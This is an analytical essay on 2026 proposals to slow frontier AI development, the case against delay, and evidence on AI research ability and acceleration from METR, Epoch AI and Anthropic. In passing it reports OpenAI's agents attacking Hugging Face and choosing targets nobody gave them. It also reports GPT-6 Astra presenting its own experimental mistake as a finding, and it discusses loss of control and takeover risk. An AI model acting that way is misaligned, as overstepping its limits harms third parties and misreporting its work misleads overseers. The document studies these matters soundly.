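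The warnings may still be true. Executives who profit from speed have less reason than most to exaggerate the need to slow down, though a company in first place could also gain from a rule that preserved its lead by holding everyone back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would partly address this concern, since a government agency could block Anthropic's training runs too. The companies' lobbying for or against such a law will be better evidence of their sincerity than the essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have a long history of paying lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public.

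Amodei uses what he calls the "Race to the Top" to defend building frontier models. A company that builds carefully and still succeeds shows its rivals that they could do the same, and attracts people who care about safety. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

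Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic could still raise other companies' standards from second place, though less effectively. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. If so, persuading others to copy them would not achieve enough.

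Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so the strategy is hard to test as a whole, but parts of it are easier to check. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies' chief executives signed, recommended similar steps for the industry. That fits Amodei's account, though government pressure may explain it equally well, and letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice compared with losing time.

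Delay is a harder test of Amodei's argument. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His argument will look much stronger if rivals accept similar delays. It will look weak if they copy Anthropic's use of evaluators but spend the six weeks catching up, or if Anthropic shortens its delays whenever a competitor gets close.

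Anthropic's speed also matters. The doubling that ABC News reported mostly predates Amodei's call for a slowdown, so it is weak evidence of whether he meant it. Another doubling in 2027 would be hard to reconcile with that call. If Anthropic's AI matched the best AI researchers while the company's head of alignment science still saw no plan for superintelligence, Amodei would have to explain why it was not yet time to keep his promise to stop.

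## The case against any deliberate delay

Some people oppose even the modest slowdown that Amodei wants. When Amodei repeated his call at a San Francisco conference in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for the opposite: "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so it profits from the race. Later that month the business executive Ravi Kumar S published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) in TIME.

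Some opponents of delay doubt that research parity would speed up research much, and others think fast progress would be safe. Still others accept that parity would bring fast and dangerous progress but think a delay would make things worse.

### What a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. He compares building it to a risky heart operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

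Bostrom starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would have about 1,400, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

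Few people want to rule out superintelligence forever, so Bostrom's calculations about timing are more useful. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years, and it is usually shorter when safety research is very slow, because waiting then achieves little.

Bostrom accepts that AI could be extremely dangerous, but he denies that a long delay is worthwhile. Under many of his assumptions, however, the best plan is to move quickly until AI is very capable and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A short pause around research parity might fit that plan.

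About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. A year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save more lives than it lost, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. Amodei thinks slowing down by a year or two and using the time for alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). If he is right, and the risk of extinction is at least several per cent, the delay would be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

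Many people also care about those who haven't been born yet. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving them out. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a large chance of extinction, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

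A delay could also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proposes a test that considers only the dangers of AI. Under this test, a company should wait another month if the extra safety research would prevent more harm later than existing models are likely to cause during that month. The simplest version assumes that the company would then proceed just as it would have without the delay. In practice, it would have more compute by then and might go faster.

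The economic cost is easier to bear. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones, who went on leave in June to work for Anthropic, thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automated nearly every task that holds the economy back (*AI and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Reaching 5% growth a year late would leave people about 3% poorer in each later year than they would otherwise have been. They would still be much richer than people are now, so this seems a small loss to accept for avoiding even a modest chance of catastrophe.

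### Losing the lead to a rival

People who oppose a delay because they worry about rivals usually accept that AI matching the best researchers would speed up research, and their argument is stronger if it does. A country that falls a few months behind can catch up when AI improves slowly, but during an intelligence explosion those months might decide which country controls the most powerful technology in the world. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China.

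John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that limits on individual companies or countries would be unlikely to last until China, the United States and the leading AI companies were all "sitting at the same table". He compares the situation to the nuclear arms race, which eventually became so dangerous that the rivals had to start discussing limits. He objects to slowing down alone, and his comparison gives some hope that countries could slow down together.

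Some advocates of pacing think the United States could safely slow down first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. American companies could therefore lose a few months' lead in methods and still keep a large advantage. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, including export controls failing and China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

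The lead is also worth less if nobody can control the resulting AI. An AI takeover would be as bad for the country that won the race as for the one that lost. People who accept that parity is dangerous therefore need to show that losing to a rival would be worse than the extra risk of hurrying. That is plausible if the risk of takeover is small and the rival is a dictatorship, but it doesn't follow just because the rival won't stop.

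### Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies

A slowdown could be very profitable for the companies asking for one. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that their calls may be sincere, but points out that the leading companies could use the time to work on things that have lagged behind their models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, observes that a race to spend billions on ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI had particular reason to care about their pitch in September. According to The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), both were competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

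If a leading company and its rivals all had to slow down, the leader could keep charging for its existing models while spending less on new ones. Smaller companies might also struggle to pay for the audits and licences that a law required. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes two or perhaps three companies as already forming an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

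Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, made a harsher accusation in November, writing that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers to keep AI under his own control and get a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic. Anthropic denies ever having sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

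LeCun also denies that the danger is real. His interview with Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reported that LeCun blames the recent attacks by AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test models. Better sandboxes would help, but a leak doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents chose targets that nobody had given them. If companies can't yet build a reliable sandbox for today's agents, that is also a reason to worry about more capable agents.

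Without LeCun's further claim, the argument about profit is weak evidence about whether parity is dangerous, because executives can benefit from a rule that also protects everyone else. The Conversation cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Competition between AI companies could have similar effects, so it would be unwise to let them police themselves or race without any restraint.

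Some advocates of delay share the concern about concentrated power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. A rule limiting only the largest training runs, which Hendrycks proposes, could also favour smaller developers by giving them time to catch up.

Continuing at full speed might concentrate power even more. If parity greatly accelerates research, the first company to reach it could pull far ahead of the others. The worry about market position is therefore most convincing if parity would speed up research only a little, because competitors would then probably catch up without government intervention.

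### Whether slow adoption makes a delay unnecessary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society slowly, however fast it improves in the laboratory, because people and organisations will take a long time to change how they work. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they don't claim its effects will be small.

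Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to look for ways to speed up the trials, and think it is a mistake to assume that a clever enough AI would make obstacles like this disappear. They complain that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

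Jones's model of the economy supports part of this. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. When AI automates some tasks, the slower tasks left to people still limit total output. This effect may last for decades, though Jones expects AI to transform the economy eventually.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to harm. Many safeguards would then belong in places that use AI or that criminals might attack with it, such as hospitals, banks and power companies. This is a good reason to invest in those safeguards whatever happens to frontier development.

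If adoption is slow, a delay might also cause fewer deaths than Bostrom fears. When hospitals and regulators already have more promising drugs than they can test, finding more a year later does patients little harm. But if each drug takes ten years to test and there is no queue, a drug found a year late still reaches patients a year late.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that fast progress in the laboratory is as dangerous as others think. They also doubt that AI can yet do all of AI research. In the first results from their project to test this, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by frontier AI agents. The group sees a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended tasks. It plans to repeat the tests with better models.

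In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their account of AI holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past. He isn't very worried about that, because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be true of jobs, but people who want a delay are mostly worried about losing control of AI through just such a break.

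An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without needing Hugging Face to adopt them first. AI companies could lose control of their systems within months even if hospitals took decades to change, and safeguards in hospitals would do little about that.

Slow institutions may also be a reason to slow AI down. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare", and society could use some of that time to build resilience. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as they think it has for opponents of self-driving cars.

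Another worry is that people would use the time badly. According to the legal review site Jotwell, the 2025 essay implies that today's preparations for superintelligence will turn out to be aimed at the wrong thing. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules about AI systems that don't exist yet, but it is much less convincing against protecting models from theft or letting outsiders inspect the companies, since both would be useful in many possible futures.

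### Whether anyone can define what to slow down

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI companies already use AI to filter data, write code and set up experiments. A law that banned "AI improving AI" would therefore ban ordinary work at all of them. A later threshold is hard to choose because AI's role has grown gradually. Anthropic says its staff first wrote their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then used agents that could write and edit entire files.

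The same term can also describe very different futures. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who works on open models, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer clusters within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier, but won't make the models very different in nature or lead to general superintelligence. Some people call this process recursive self-improvement, but he prefers "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling". Erdil has similar doubts about an intelligence explosion. Other critics can object to the vagueness without taking a position on whether research will get easier or lead to general superintelligence, since a delay that nobody can define won't help even if the danger is real.

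"Pacing" is also vague. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it means or how to carry it out. As a result, opponents attack proposals that nobody has made, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht finds it much easier to say that the frontier needs pacing than to defend any of the flawed ways to do it.

However, a regulator can limit something measurable without defining recursive self-improvement. For example, it can require a waiting period of a set number of days after training ends. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would make companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and cap the share that goes to making models more capable, with a suggested cap of 15%. The company in their illustration starts at 64%, so this would be a drastic change,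 and an auditor would almost certainly notice if the company ignored the cap.

Companies and auditors would still argue about what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful, and the company would want to call it safety research. Tax officials have a similar problem when they decide which spending qualifies for a research credit. Companies exploit the unclear cases, but governments can still run the credit. A compute cap could work the same way if the auditors understood the research and the penalties were large enough.

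Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI down at some point, whether or not anyone has a good definition by then. More accidents, or news of very fast progress, could frighten politicians into it. He thinks they will adopt a flawed version unless people work out the details beforehand. If so, critics who find today's proposals too vague should want someone to write better ones soon, even if they hope nobody ever uses them.

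## How close AI systems are to the best human researchers

As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems can finish well-specified technical tasks that would take a skilled person about a week. They are much less reliable at choosing what to investigate, designing a sound experiment and working out what the results mean. The best researchers do all of these well, so AI does not yet match them. The size of the gap is harder to establish, because the work AI does badly is also the hardest to measure.

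### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version of the test in use before this November. That version had more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could check whether an attempt had succeeded. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to try most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the other tasks, it relied mainly on experts' estimates.

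Each AI agent then tried every task six times. METR fitted a curve to the results that gives the chance *p* of an agent completing a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the agent's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

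A horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a horizon of a week may therefore fail a particular week-long task, even after several tries.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, along with some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

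That is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this forecast was much too conservative.

### Why the horizons are becoming less reliable

Cotra also gave reasons not to take the recent figures literally. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The model could also do nearly everything in the test, which makes it hard to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in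 the November update should help, but human times for such tasks are expensive to collect, and estimates are a poor substitute for them.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to test the effect of uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

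At the present doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. An error of that size hardly affects an estimate of whether parity is two years away or ten, but it matters a lot to a company deciding whether to start its next training run.

METR's choice of people for comparison is a bigger problem for judging parity. These professionals were skilled, but they were new to each task and lacked the background knowledge a regular employee would have. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A one-week horizon therefore means an agent can often do what a capable newcomer does in a week. The best researchers at a frontier company know its code and its past failures, and may get much more done in the same week.

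### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update also included tasks that a computer cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

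Models are getting better at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be fairly low if METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A handful of human ratings can show that a model has improved, but they aren't enough to calculate when it will catch up with the best human researchers.

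OpenAI has found a similar weakness in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. Evidently, an agent can fail at a few hours of real company work even if it finishes week-long tasks in tests.

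*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work, using the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from other benchmark scores, and the companies may count success differently. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings of task length, or 18 months at METR's current rate. However, the gap widened between June and October, which is a stronger reason to doubt that parity will come soon, because it suggests that agents are improving more slowly at real research than on tests.

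OpenAI's description of its own system fits this evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the company's "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

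Epoch AI has tested models on the jobs its own employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first full round of tests in October. The tasks, in five categories, included designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI graded the output against the requirements it would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

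In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI graded the work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

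The models' weaknesses in research were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This last failing could be especially damaging in automated research, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model and get thousands of proposals, but it needs a way to recognise the good ones.

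A technically competent agent can mislead its user. In the October study, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

A score of 65% could overstate how close AI is to doing the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. But the scores could also make progress look slower than it is, because a test that drops each task once AI has mastered it will always show AI falling short. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly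 automates that work.

Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not train frontier models, so its tasks cover only part of what the best AI researchers do. But planning projects and interpreting experiments are central to both jobs. The newest models' failures at planning and interpretation are better evidence of how close they are to the best human researchers than their success at long coding tasks.

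### How much research Claude "leads"

Patel reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The figure, which Anthropic gave in its September proposal for measuring AI development, seems to suggest parity is closer.

Anthropic presents this as a measure of how far AI, rather than people, is building the next version of AI. "Leads" therefore describes who does the work, not whether Claude does it as well as Anthropic's best researchers would. A company may reasonably give a job to an AI that is slightly worse than a person but much faster.

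Leading a piece of work also doesn't have to include deciding that it was worth doing. Someone could fairly say that AI leads any task on which it reaches a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, even though a human still supervises. Anthropic judged in June that Claude was much worse than skilled people at choosing goals, and the rise to 26% is compatible with that if people still chose most of the projects.

The increase is still remarkable, since Claude led almost nothing six months earlier. Anthropic's staff have presumably found they can rely on it for much more. The share can't keep growing at this rate, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The remaining work is also likely to be harder, since people tend to hand over the easiest jobs first.

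Anthropic produced the figure itself and plans to let embedded evaluators monitor it. The evaluators could make it much more informative by reporting which kinds of work Claude leads. A rise from 26% to 50% would be weak evidence of parity if it came from debugging, but much stronger evidence if it came from Claude choosing the company's large experiments.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks mathematics shows how quickly these remaining weaknesses could stop mattering. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By October 2026 AI had solved in 88 hours a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize.

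Patel argues that AI improved quickly at mathematics because mathematicians can check a proof. A system can try a huge number of approaches, combine ideas from distant fields and keep whatever works. Patel thinks much of AI research works the same way, because researchers can run a new training method and measure whether the model gets better. Persistence and wide knowledge might therefore achieve a great deal there without brilliant insight.

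The Transformer is Patel's main historical example. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers had seen that a technique called attention could help models connect distant parts of a text and make training easier to spread across many chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. An AI system that kept combining known ideas might have done so.

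This example looks easier in hindsight than it was. A researcher in 2015 had many promising ideas to combine and no way of knowing which combination would transform the field. Testing them all would have taken far more compute than anyone had. Today's companies have more compute, but their experiments are also much bigger, so they still need to choose carefully which ones to run.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage Patel quotes, accepts that AI systems are starting to automate mathematical proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

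Patel's reply is a good argument about how much AI can achieve but a less convincing one that AI matches the best human researchers, so he and Ord can both be right. Mathematicians chose the Millennium Prize problems and stated precisely what would count as a solution, so the AI did not have to come up with a powerful question itself. The best researchers at an AI company are valuable partly because they find the questions.

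Skill in mathematics also carries over imperfectly to other technical work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. On the software engineering index, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a breakthrough in mathematics predicts similar progress on every task whose results a computer can check.

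### The objections Patel answered

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), Patel answered a reader who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like the abilities Patel had described. Patel agreed that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, Patel said, but it can't edit videos for Patel's podcast. Patel claims only that AI will become very good at AI research, and that those gains will then lead to more general systems.

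Patel's distinction between AI research and ordinary jobs is a fair answer to someone who works in another field, since parity concerns only AI research. But it can't explain why OpenAI's agents have similar trouble with AI research itself.

Cindy Wu raised a more serious objection. A system can only improve a score after somebody has defined one, and Wu thinks most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague aim into a score that the system can't cheat. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with other tasks. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

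These measures differ greatly in usefulness. Predicting unseen text gives a clear result after any training run, so it is a good guide for small improvements. Passing the relativity test would be impressive, but researchers would learn little from repeated failures about what to change. Somebody has to decide which measure to trust at each stage, and notice when a better score no longer means a better model. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-6 Astra drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate figure of 22%.

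Wu also doubted that AI could easily produce the data that models need. In reply, Patel described a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that matched them presumably could too.

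This answers part of Wu's objection. The study used public datasets and concerned pre-training, where the aim is simple and hard to cheat. Wu's worry applies more to later training, where models practise tasks and someone has to decide what counts as doing them well. METR's evaluation-design task tests that skill fairly directly, and models still do badly on it.

### What an adequate test of parity would measure

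A test of parity should compare AI with the best researchers on the whole job. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful standard in its definition of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company reaches that point roughly when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. People might still contribute at that stage, because people and AI together could do better than either alone.

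To turn this into an experiment, a company could give a team of AI agents and a team of excellent researchers the same starting model, the same compute and several months. Both teams would get a broad goal, such as making the model as capable as possible for a fixed cost, and choose their own projects. Outside judges would compare the finished models on tests that neither team had seen. They would also check how many of each team's reported findings held up when somebody repeated the experiments, which would expose mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's.

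Few companies would want to run this test, because it would use a lot of compute and top researchers would have to give up their AI tools for months. A simpler test could measure research taste alone. A company could ask AI systems and its best researchers to predict which of its many unpublished experiments worked. The AI systems could not have access to the results, and a good score would not prove that they could invent experiments. But if they still did clearly worse than the best researchers, the company would have good evidence that its AI had not reached parity.

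Either test would have to include the models that companies use internally. METR's November update covers public models, but the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. An outside evaluator who tests only released models could therefore report that AI falls short of the best researchers when a company's internal systems already match them.

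## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research well before it matches the best researchers, and companies' unreleased models may already be doing so. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence confidential, and the public evidence is also consistent with a much smaller speedup.

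One measure of a speedup in AI progress is the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. At a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Its researchers may have to work much more than twice as fast to achieve this, because progress also depends on compute.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public details before publication. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates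 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The data also included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work and the company's forecasts for a future model, according to METR, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR saw scores for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

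Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this confidential material could help rival developers speed up. The material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might be holding research back. METR could still disclose that its conclusions depended on this material, and METR warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let outside researchers debate which interpretation was right, though it might not have settled the question.

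METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

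Some evidence suggests that METR was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The disagreement was small, but METR's wording was less reassuring than Anthropic's.

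### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks on one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones get almost everything right.

The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses the values that best fit the observed scores. In simplified form,

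expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that have never taken the same test can still get places on the same scale, provided that other models have taken both tests.

METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

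That interval does not account for every reasonable way to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9 under other choices. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

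Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would favor the lower estimate and the second the higher one, but the public evidence is not enough to tell which is correct.

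Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

More fundamentally, a point on the index has no fixed meaning, yet comparing two rates assumes that a ten-point gain today represents as much progress as one in 2024. The strongest models also get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, so their positions on the index depend heavily on the few that are still hard for them. Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete evaluations no longer captured further improvement.

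### Separating AI from other causes

Models improve when developers use more compute to train them or make better use of the compute they have. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration after that only if it began growing faster. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training compute and is confident that faster growth was not the cause.

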